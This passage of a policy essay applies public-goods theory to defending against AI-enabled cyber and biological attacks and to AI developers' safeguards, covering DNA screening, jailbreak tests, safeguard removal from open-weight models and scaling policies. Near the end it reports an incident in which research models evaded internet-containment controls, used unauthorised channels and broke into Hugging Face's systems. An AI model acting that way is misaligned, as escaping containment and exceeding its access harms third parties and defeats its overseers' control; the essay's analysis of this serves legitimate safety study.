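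The table compares four to seven months (about 122 to 213 days) with the time from reporting a flaw to installing its patch. It assumes that maintainers release a patch either after two weeks, which Anthropic gives as the average for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview, or after the full 90 days. It also assumes that ten systems install the patch independently and at a steady rate, as in the earlier example.

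| Time to release the patch | Median time to install it | Half the systems have it | All ten probably have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 43 days | day 57 | day 182 |
| 14 days | 87 days | day 101 | day 353 |
| 90 days | 43 days | day 133 | day 258 |
| 90 days | 87 days | day 177 | day 429 |

A seven-month lead gives half the systems time to get the patch in every case, and a four-month lead does so in the first two. For ten systems that trust one another, a four-month lead is never long enough, and a seven-month lead is long enough only if both repair and installation are fairly quick. These figures start from the day of the report, but for a flaw that Anthropic found in September, five months of the lead had already passed.

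The estimate implies that open-weight models would catch up with Mythos Preview between early August and early November, counting from the launch of Glasswing in April. Early access gave defenders time to find far more flaws than they could repair. By 2 November, 4,458 flaws reported to maintainers still had no known patch, and Anthropic had more than 28,000 possible flaws that it had neither sent for outside review nor reported.

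The estimate is for models in general, though, and Mythos Preview's lead could be longer or shorter than usual. Some evidence suggests that it was shorter from the start. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, came close to Mythos Preview on most of the benchmarks Anthropic cited. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims Mythos has found over ten thousand major security vulnerabilities* describes a study in which publicly available models rediscovered some of the flaws credited to Mythos. Rediscovering a flaw under controlled conditions may be easier than finding it first, and companies can monitor the use of models they run on their own servers. But for at least some flaws, attackers may not have needed to wait for an open-weight model.

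Restricting access still has some effect. Moody's thinks high computing costs and limited access to the best models are holding back fully autonomous attacks, though probably only for a while. It found no public record of attackers running a campaign as large as the accidental breaches that AI developers' own models caused during testing. Google's discovery in November shows how the restriction can fail, because some of the models in the attack system ran on the operator's own computers, where no AI company could cut him off.

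The lead is most useful to organisations that can both find and repair flaws. Mozilla could fix Firefox as soon as it knew what was wrong, and cloud companies often fix flaws on their own servers without any action by customers. A hospital that can't restart its servers until it has tested a patch gains much less, because a better model for finding flaws doesn't remove the need for that testing.

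## Which rule governs defence against AI-assisted biological attacks?

Barrett describes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, which fits prevention fairly well. But once an outbreak has begun, countries can still detect it early, develop a vaccine and make it harder for the disease to spread, and these tasks depend much less on the least careful actor.

### How much does AI help a novice?

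AI could make attacks more likely by helping untrained people do work that used to require a specialist. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of this so far. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

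Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69 per cent of them grew cells successfully, against 55 per cent of the others. None of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62.

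The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to combine the tasks.

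The models tested are now more than a year old, and the results provide little evidence about how much AI helps trained biologists. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the US think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), predicts that this will probably be the last trial of its kind to find no substantial effect. Its writers work at Sentinel Bio, a charitable funder that helped pay for the trial and also funds work on DNA screening.

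Even a modest effect from AI matters if many people attempt an attack. Suppose 100 people try and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 10 per cent. That rises to 13 per cent if AI multiplies each person's chance by 1.4, and to 23 per cent if AI multiplies it by 2.6.

### Is DNA screening a weakest-link good?

Engineering a pandemic pathogen almost always requires synthetic DNA, which specialised companies make to order. Before shipping an order, a careful supplier compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. IFP and its research partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points where defenders might intervene, and found none as promising.

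Screening looks like a weakest-link good because an attacker refused by one supplier can still place the same order with a careless one, however strict the first is. IFP disagrees, arguing that an attacker who doesn't know which suppliers screen risks an investigation every time he orders, so partial coverage can deter him or get him caught.

A small model shows when each view is right. Let s be the share of suppliers that screen, e the chance that screening catches a dangerous order, and r the chance that a blocked order puts an end to the attacker's plans, for example because the supplier reports him. If he picks suppliers at random, each order gets through with probability a = 1 − se. If it doesn't, he either stops or tries again. His chance of eventually succeeding is

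P = a / (a + r·s·e)

The table assumes that screening catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders. In the first two columns of results, half of all blocked orders stop the attacker.

| Share of suppliers that screen | He knows which ones do not | He picks at random | He picks at random, and blocked orders have no consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 71% | 100% |
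| 80% | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| 100% | 18% | 18% | 100% |

If the attacker knows which suppliers do not screen, screening is strictly weakest-link and achieves nothing until the last supplier joins. If he has to guess, and a wrong guess can send him to prison, each additional supplier that screens helps more than the one before. But if he can keep trying without consequences, even universal screening eventually fails, because it misses one order in ten. Reporting suspicious orders and keeping records therefore matter as much as blocking orders.

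IFP's own model, built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, has similar components. Raising coverage from 10 to 20 per cent achieves almost nothing in the model, and rapid gains begin only above 50 to 60 per cent. IFP proposes a target of 80 per cent of suppliers by 2030, though it adds that this figure is not a special threshold. The model is available only on request, so the general shape of the curve is easier to trust than the exact percentages.

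IFP also compares screening to LoJack, a hidden car-tracking device that sharply reduced theft in some cities although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had it. This comparison makes partial coverage look better than it is. If 2 per cent of cars carry the device, a thief who steals 50 cars has a 64 per cent chance of taking at least one that has it, but a biological attacker doesn't need to repeat his crime 50 times.

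Keeping attackers uncertain about which suppliers screen also has a drawback, because honest customers can't favour suppliers that screen if they can't tell which ones do. IFP describes a German supplier that adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for US federal research grants, which at the time required them to buy from suppliers that screen. A public list of suppliers that screen would help those customers, but it would also help attackers avoid those suppliers. A law requiring every supplier in a country to screen removes the need for a list.

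### How many suppliers screen, and how well?

*Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another US think tank, cites experts who estimate that 20 per cent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened, which seems close to IFP's target. But Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) find in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening.

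These figures are compatible because the first is based on orders and the second on suppliers. Many of the largest suppliers screen, and they receive a large share of the orders. But an attacker chooses the supplier, so the screening suppliers' market share offers little protection. Suppose that 10 of 200 suppliers (5 per cent) screen and handle 80 per cent of all orders. An attacker who picks a supplier at random, as in the middle column of the table, would then succeed 98 per cent of the time instead of 44 per cent. Zakaria and colleagues' count probably understates coverage, though, since some suppliers may screen without advertising it.

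Suppliers that do screen can still miss dangerous orders. In *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt reports that his laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found it surprisingly easy to obtain fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, even from companies that check their orders. In that test, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. IFP acknowledges a heated debate about the methods of a similar audit from 2025, but adds that several unpublished tests, including one that its authors worked on, also found screening inadequate. If screening caught only half of dangerous orders, the attacker's chance of success with 80 per cent coverage would rise from 44 per cent to 75 per cent.

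Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether AI could make screening less effective. They used open-source software to redesign proteins of concern, changing each protein's sequence in ways that might preserve its function. According to heise online's *Study*, they ran more than 75,000 variants through four commercial screening systems. The systems did not detect the variants reliably, so the team worked with the industry to update the screening software. GlobalSpec, a trade publication, reports that the updated systems caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences.

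The 3 per cent that the systems missed may be less worrying than it sounds, because the variants were computer predictions and nobody knows how many would work as real proteins. IFP cites laboratory tests in which a few harmless proteins, redesigned in a similar way, did not reliably keep their function. Better design tools could make such redesigned proteins more likely to work.

Writing such an update is a best-shot task. The update is also easier to distribute than a patch for web servers, because some suppliers buy their entire screening process from outside companies, and an update from one of these companies can protect many suppliers. But it has no effect at a supplier that doesn't screen.

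Deciding which sequences are dangerous is best-shot too, since every supplier can use the same list. According to IFP, industry and advisory bodies asked governments for one for nearly two decades, but no government produced a sufficiently detailed standard. In 2024 a voluntary group, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, took on the job, funded first by charitable money and later also by members' dues. It has since classified more than 1.1 million sequences. As in Weesie's model, where volunteers wait for one another, somebody acted only after a long delay.

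### Why don't all suppliers screen?

Sequence screening is cheap, and free tools exist, but checking customers takes more work. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs between $70 and $210, so AI cuts the cost of the check from 7–20 per cent of the order price to less than 2 per cent.

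A supplier still gains very little by paying for screening. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and without good records, investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to the company that made it. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* adds that a supplier that screens may lose customers who prefer a faster service. Assurances about other suppliers can't solve this problem, because the supplier has little at stake itself. This explains why an executive from a DNA company makes the unusual request, in The Scientist's *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, that the government regulate the industry.

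The benefits to society are much larger. IFP cites an analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, which estimates that mandatory screening in the UK would bring £3.50 of benefits for every £1 it cost.

The US government has mostly relied on its power as a buyer. It issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and, in 2024, a framework that required recipients of federal research money to buy only from gene suppliers that screen. An executive order overturned this requirement in 2025 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, 2026). A new policy followed in late 2026, but it applies only to federally funded science, and Congress would have to act to cover other customers (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would do this by directing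 the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen both orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026).

*Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* notes that existing laws forbid US suppliers from providing certain regulated or export-controlled sequences to unauthorised people, whoever pays for the order.

The UK has voluntary screening guidance, and its government has called mandatory screening a priority. The EU's proposed Biotech Act would require screening. IFP said in June 2026 that such mandates were not yet in force.

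Even if both the US and the EU required screening, their rules would cover only about 36 per cent of the roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, which is below the level at which IFP's model predicts rapid gains. Adding China, which has another 33 per cent, would bring coverage to 69 per cent. The remaining 11 percentage points needed to reach the 80 per cent target would have to come from other countries or from suppliers that screen voluntarily. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects access to the US market to give foreign suppliers a reason to screen as well, but that should work only on suppliers that want American customers.

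### Detecting an outbreak

Detection is a weaker-link public good. Suppose that cases of a new disease double every five days, and that one country would notice it after 100 cases and another only after 6,400. If the outbreak starts in the second country, the response begins 30 days later, against an outbreak 64 times as large. Other countries can shorten this delay, because a traveller may carry the disease to a hospital that recognises it, but by then it has crossed a border.

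The rule also depends on how the outbreak starts. A natural outbreak could begin in many places, which brings surveillance closer to summation, but an attacker can choose the country with the worst surveillance.

Gaps in detection can occur in rich countries too. The H5N1 bird flu virus spread among American dairy cattle for about four months before anyone confirmed it in March 2024. Some farmers then declined to test their herds because a positive result could disrupt their business. Detection helps everyone else, but whoever reports an outbreak may bear much of the cost, whether that is a farmer or a country that depends on trade and tourism.

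Some countries also lack the means to keep their defences working, whatever assurance they have about what other countries will do. In 2023, armed forces in Sudan seized the national public health laboratory in Khartoum, according to the online magazine Think Global Health. The laboratory held live samples of cholera, polio and measles, and power cuts threatened their containment.

Think Global Health also reports that the World Health Organization, which helps such countries, faced a $2.5 billion shortfall after the United States withdrew its funding, which had once made up a fifth of the organization's total. The US administration's 2026 budget proposal included $30 million more for modernising disease surveillance but would have dismantled the Global Health Center at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Congress later rejected most of the health cuts. The proposal still fits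 Barrett's expectation that states prefer defences whose benefits they can keep for themselves, even though gaps in surveillance abroad can delay warnings at home.

### Developing and distributing a vaccine

In the defence against COVID-19, developing a vaccine took less time than supplying it to low-income countries. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the UK authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months later. According to IFP, the rollout was the fastest in history, yet low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage.

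Barrett classes vaccine development as best-shot, but additional developers are useful because nobody knows which design will work until the trials are over. If each candidate has an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 89 per cent. Development is therefore better-shot at the start and becomes best-shot once there is a good vaccine. It suits a decentralised defence well, because a failed candidate wastes money but does not make the others less likely to work.

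As with software flaws, the result has to be shared, because a company that keeps its patents and manufacturing methods to itself has produced something closer to a private good.

Manufacturing and distribution are closer to summation. Each factory adds doses to the total, and each dose protects the person who receives it and may also slow the spread. Because recipients benefit directly, free riding is a smaller problem here than in the ten-actor example, at least while people fear the disease. Rich countries bought doses early to protect their own citizens. Low-income countries had the same reason to want them but had less money and manufacturing capacity. In an attack with a faster-spreading or deadlier pathogen, more people would die while those countries waited for doses.

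### Clean air and masks

Filters, ventilation and masks can slow an outbreak before a vaccine exists. They work against many airborne pathogens, so nobody has to identify the disease before buying them. This makes them useful against an AI-designed pathogen that is not on any screening list.

Suppose that each infected person infects 1.5 others on average, always indoors, and that cleaning the air in a building prevents 60 per cent of the infections there. If people spend a share f of their indoor time in buildings with clean air, and mix evenly across buildings, the average falls to

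R = 1.5 × (1 − 0.6f)

| Share of indoor time in clean air | People each case infects | Cases in the tenth round of infection, per initial case |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | 58 |
| 30% | 1.23 | 8 |
| 60% | 0.96 | 0.7 |

If people use all buildings equally, each building fitted with filters lowers R by the same amount, whoever owns it, so filtration is a summation good. A landlord who refuses to install filters makes the outbreak slightly worse but does not undo what the others have done. The last row shows that a defence can stop an outbreak without covering every building, because the outbreak shrinks once each case infects fewer than one other person on average.

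The owner of an air filter or a stock of masks keeps part of the benefit. Clean air protects the people in the building first, and it reduces ordinary colds and influenza even without an attack. A hospital with its own masks can keep working when other hospitals have run out, and in this respect masks resemble Brooks's inland dike. Organisations should therefore provide some of these defences voluntarily, but still too few, because an employer who weighs the cost of a filter against sick days does not count the infections it prevents elsewhere.

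Masks are also hard to get during an outbreak, when a hospital that waited to order has to compete with every other hospital, so the masks bought in advance matter most.

### Who pays for a defence against a rare attack?

A company that sells treatments for a biological attack may wait decades for its first sale. Suppose a drug costs $500 million to develop and the chance of an attack is 1 per cent a year. The chance of any sales in the first ten years is then less than 10 per cent. To break even on average over that period, the company would have to earn more than $5 billion if an attack occurred, before allowing for interest or the cost of making the drug.

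It could not count on being allowed to charge that much. In a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett writes that new vaccines for poor countries face a similar obstacle, because governments find it hard to commit to paying companies for their research. Once the drug exists, the research money has been spent, and a government in an emergency has a strong incentive to insist on a low price. Investors who foresee this will not fund the research.

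The drug could still be well worth buying. If an attack would cost the United States $1 trillion and the drug would prevent a tenth of the damage, its expected benefit over ten years is nearly $10 billion. By Barrett's test for a polio vaccine, the United States would gain enough to pay the whole cost alone. But it would have to pay before the attack, by funding the research directly or buying a stockpile.

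New biosecurity companies depend heavily on governments doing this. Investors have put $30 million into Valthos, which builds software for responding to biological threats, and $15 million into Red Queen Bio, which designs treatments. Their most obvious customers are public agencies whose budgets change with politics. The 2026 budget proposal would have cut $361 million from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which funds the development of vaccines and drugs for emergencies, and $95 million from Project BioShield, which buys them. Congress rejected these cuts too, but a company planning ten years of research can't assume it always will.

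An attack would probably increase funding for biodefence, but the money might go to the wrong defences. After the anthrax letters of 2001, US biodefence spending rose from about $700 million that year to about $4 billion in 2002 and nearly $8 billion in 2005. Much of it paid for protection against anthrax. For a decade, nearly half the budget of the country's emergency medical stockpile went on an anthrax vaccine, which is no use against an engineered virus.

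Companies already sell screening software to DNA suppliers, but suppliers gain little from using it, so this market will stay small unless governments require screening. A mandate would raise coverage and give screening companies a steady income to keep their software up to date. Makers of air filters depend less on the law, because schools and offices can use filters every winter.

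## Which rule governs the safeguards of AI developers?

AI developers can leave everyone less safe by releasing models that help attackers, or by losing control of a model themselves. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, make the fullest attempt so far to apply the three aggregation rules to this problem. Their report, by researchers at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions, suggests one kind of safety work for each rule:

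- Aggregate effort (summation): developing shared standards for assessing whether AI systems are safe.
- Weakest link: basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction where companies develop or deploy AI.
- Single best shot: research breakthroughs, such as ways to prove mathematically that a system behaves as specified.

Blomquist and colleagues offer these as possibilities and do not test them. The suggestion about standards fits least well. Blomquist and colleagues compare safety standards to the rules on aerosol chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which needed wide participation. But damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions, so a small country that ignores the rules adds little, whereas one that ignored AI safety standards could do a lot of harm. A developer could move there and serve customers all over the world. Blomquist and colleagues themselves warn of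 this "regulatory flight", which is typical of a weakest-link good.

Writing a standard is closer to best-shot, since every developer can use the same document, just as every DNA supplier can use the same list of dangerous sequences. Testing follows summation, because two teams that look for different failures in a model will together find more than either would alone.

The weakest-link suggestion is too broad, because most countries have no company that could build a leading model. Blomquist and colleagues accept that most of the risk may come from a handful of countries. They also report that developing countries may fear that safety requirements will slow their access to the benefits of AI. If the rule covers only the companies with capable models, far fewer actors need to be careful, and most developing countries would have little to fear from it.

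### Safeguards against misuse

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and add filters to block whatever gets through. These safeguards resemble a weakest-link good, because if one model refuses a request, the user can try another. But a literal weakest-link rule would make them all pointless, because the least guarded model in the world is probably a small, old one with no safeguards, even though that model can't help with anything very dangerous.

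What matters is the least guarded model that is capable enough for the task. Let cᵢ be the capability of model i, sᵢ the strength of its safeguards, and k the capability that a harmful task requires. Protection against that task is then

X = min sᵢ, taken only over models with cᵢ ≥ k

Suppose model A has a capability of 95 and safeguards of 9, model B has a capability of 85 and safeguards of 4, and model C, an open-weight model whose safeguards someone has removed, has a capability of 75.

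| Capability the task requires | Models that are capable enough | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | A, B and C | 0 |
| 80 | A and B | 4 |
| 90 | A only | 9 |

A's safeguards achieve nothing against the easiest task, because C will help with it anyway. They are the only defence against the hardest task, so A's developer cannot rely on other developers to prevent that misuse, and their carelessness cannot undo its work. A's developer may still do too little, because most of the harm from misuse falls on other people.

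The weakest link can be a proprietary model. In tests published in July 2026, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* finds that open-weight and proprietary models have similar levels of safety overall, although open-weight models score notably lower on biological risks. But average safety is a poor guide to a weakest-link good, which depends on the least safe model. A model's safety scores may also stop being accurate after release. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describe the safeguards on open-weight models as relatively easy to remove.

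Misusers also differ in how hard they look for a weak model. Suppose that of 1,000 people who want to misuse AI, 900 try whichever model they already use and 100 search for the least guarded one. If a developer with half of all users blocks every attempt on its own model, it stops 450 of the first group and none of the second. For the 900, developers' safeguards add up, as under summation. Summation probably describes much everyday abuse, such as making fake sexual images of acquaintances. Someone planning a biological attack has much more reason to search, so the restricted minimum is the right rule for people like that.

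### How long does a safeguard last?

More models become capable of a given task over time, and each new one can lower the minimum level of safeguards among them but never raise it. A safeguard on a leading model therefore gives full protection only until a less guarded model can do the same task.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best models overall by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch compares models using an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. For each day in the 2026 period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

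This method favours open-weight models because it counts them as having caught up once they are plausibly level with an older leader. If Epoch required a higher score, the lag would be six months. Epoch adds that the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

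Other estimates cover a similar range. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap at four to eight months, and Bengio and colleagues put it at three to twelve months, depending on the capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks in October 2026.

Suppose that on 1 January a developer releases a well-guarded model that can help with a dangerous task no earlier model could manage. If Epoch's averages of four to six months apply to that task, an open-weight model will be able to help with it by between May and July. Anyone able to run that model can then avoid the first developer's safeguards. The first developer has given everyone else a few months to prepare, which helps a lot if they use the time to repair software or stock masks, and much less if they do not.

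The lag on any particular task may be shorter than these averages. A model can be four months behind overall but level on the one skill an attacker needs. It can also be further behind on that skill, for example if its developer kept dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues regard such filtering as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

### Does safety research protect everyone?

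Safety research fits the best-shot rule at the discovery stage. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to stop models from deceiving their users, every developer can adopt it, and a second discovery of the same method adds nothing. Blomquist and colleagues also note that a state with enough to gain may pay for safety work whatever others do, which is Barrett's test for a good that one country will fund alone.

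Many safety methods also make AI more powerful, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can help people supervise it but can also help them build a more capable one. A company or government that shares such work may therefore strengthen a rival. Testing protocols, shutdown mechanisms and incident response plans are easier to share because they do less to improve a model. Blomquist and colleagues warn that companies may do less safety research if they have to share all of it while still paying for it.

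A safety method protects only the systems whose developers adopt it, even if every developer knows about it. Bengio and colleagues write that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives to use them. They describe the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images as comparatively mature, and standardisation and adoption as the main constraints. Repairing software flaws has the same problem. More research will help less than the best-shot rule implies unless it also makes safety methods easier to adopt.

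### The unilateralist's curse

A developer can also do harm by releasing a model it believes is safe. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several actors who care only about the common good and could each take a step that affects everybody. Each judges for itself whether the step would do more good than harm. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic one determines what happens, so the group takes such steps more often than it should.

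*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the unilateralist's curse to the winner's curse in auctions. The winning bidder may well have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

Suppose that releasing a model would do 1 unit of harm, and that each developer's estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that release would be beneficial. The table gives the chance that at least one developer releases the model, assuming that the errors are independent.

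| Number of developers able to release it | Any one can decide | A majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 15 | 93% | less than 0.1% |

Under the unilateralist's curse, one developer's release can expose the whole world, just as one developer's vaccine can protect it under the best-shot rule. Restraint is therefore a weakest-link good, and the group is only as cautious as its least cautious member. This applies most clearly to open-weight models, because a developer cannot take back parameters that others have already downloaded.

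A developer with little at stake has to be paid or forced to cooperate. A developer that shares the others' aims but is more optimistic about releasing a model may only need to learn that fourteen others could have released a similar one and decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that discourages acting alone in such cases.

Their principle can also prevent beneficial steps. If release would do good worth 1 and any of five developers could veto it, the same arithmetic gives a 58 per cent chance that at least one would. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action has mostly been good for the world, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support their principle. The concession matters less for steps that could be catastrophic and irreversible, because people might not have survived such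 a catastrophe to record it.

The assumption of independent errors probably makes the curse look worse than it is, because developers read the same research and run similar tests. If all fifteen made exactly the same error, the chance of a release would be 16 per cent again. The assumption that developers care only about the common good makes the curse look milder than it is, because a company that expects to profit from a release will go ahead at a level of risk that an impartial judge would reject.

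### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, one developer's lapse harmed a company that had no part in it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how several OpenAI models got round controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal tests of their hacking ability. The models communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, then into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and one that OpenAI had never released, a research model, was mainly responsible.

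CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the OpenAI ag
behaviour behind the intrusion emerged more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others, and that its agents reached other third parties' systems.

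OpenAI's competitors could not have prevented this by guarding their own models better, but Hugging Face could limit the damage. The programmer Simon Willison reconstructed the events from a talk OpenAI gave in August (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved and found that Hugging Face had already done so. An outsider's own security can therefore still limit the damage, which makes containment a weaker-link good, like baggage screening.

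To see how much the least careful developer matters, suppose five developers each have some independent chance per year of a serious accident that harms outsiders.

| Each developer's risk | Chance of at least one accident in a year |
|---|---|
| All five at 2% | 9.6% |
| Four at 2%, one at 20% | 26.2% |
| Three at 2%, one at 1%, one at 20% | 25.5% |
| Four at 2%, one at 10% | 17.0% |

Total risk falls by nine percentage points if the careless developer halves its own risk, but by less than one point if a careful developer does the same.

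The careless developer is not always the same company, though. The safeguards on OpenAI's released model GPT-5.6 Sol held in the tests published the same month, so OpenAI was among the better developers at preventing customer misuse while it was failing to contain its own research models. Ranking developers by the safeguards on their public products would not have predicted this accident.

The breach also fits the view that adopting safeguards is a bigger problem than discovering them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the company's production guardrails would have flagged the models' behaviour as unsafe, but OpenAI had not applied them to these tests.

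That conclusion is OpenAI's own, and the outside check on it was limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the earlier warning signs.

### Do developers match each other?

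Weakest-link theory predicts that developers will match one another's safeguards, whether others raise or lower them. In laboratory experiments, small groups matched at a high level far more often than large ones. Only a few companies can build the most capable models, so they may also find it easier to match at a high level.

Anthropic's safety policy looks like an example of matching downwards. The original policy of September 2023 defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The company dropped this promise in February 2026. According to the publication Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead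 over a competitor.

Anthropic's new policy uses almost the same argument as weakest-link theory. If one developer paused while others went ahead, Anthropic writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors, which remained in the 8 July version.

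Pausing only when well ahead is also consistent with the restricted minimum. A developer that is well ahead is the only source of the most dangerous capabilities, so its pause protects everyone. Once others catch up, a pause by that developer alone removes only one of several sources.

But Anthropic could have made the same change for other reasons:

- A pause would cost it customers and revenue whatever it did for safety, and a company that wanted to escape an expensive promise could use the same argument. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The remark fits either motive.
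- Anthropic's announcement presents the new version as the result of what it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of use.
- The change may be smaller than it looks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, participants disagree about whether the early commitments ever implied that Anthropic would pause alone, since writing from that period also mentioned escape clauses.

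The evidence doesn't settle which of these mattered most. The July tests count against a strict version of the theory, because Anthropic and OpenAI kept much stronger safeguards than some of their rivals. If the extra effort were wasted, neither company would have had a reason to pay for it. One explanation is that their models could help with tasks that weaker models could not. Another is that misuse of a model also harms its developer, through lawsuits, lost customers or bad publicity, which gives the developer a private reason to guard it.

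A conditional promise can be at least as good as an unconditional one. In the baggage example, each airline was willing to screen if it could be sure that the other would, and a developer in that position could sensibly say "we will pause if you do". This helps only if rivals say the same and each can check on the others, because nobody pauses if they all just wait. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) discusses a provision that lets Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards. Mengesha approves of the conditional form but objects that this condition can only relax a commitment.

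A possible case of matching upwards occurred in September 2026. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. Events follow the same order in Varian's sequential game, where the first actor puts in high effort because it expects the next to follow.

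It would also be expected if both companies were reacting to the same events. The breach of Hugging Face had happened two months earlier, OpenAI's report on it had appeared in August, and both companies had reason to reassure governments and customers. Making a pledge is easier than giving outsiders real access, so the access evaluators receive will be better evidence of matching than the announcements were.

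On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. A joint agreement suits a weakest-link good better than a promise by one company, because each signatory gets some assurance about the others.

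The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that breaks it faces only embarrassment. All six signatories are also American, whereas the best open-weight model in Epoch's data from May was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. For any task that such a model can help with, the weakest link would stay the same even if all six companies behaved carefully. The accord could be more useful for preventing accidents like the one in July, which are more likely to involve the most capable models, because most of the signatories build such models.

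Nobody knows how much control is enough, either, and in the Vienna experiment that kind of uncertainty made pledges much less effective.

### Who prepares for a failure?

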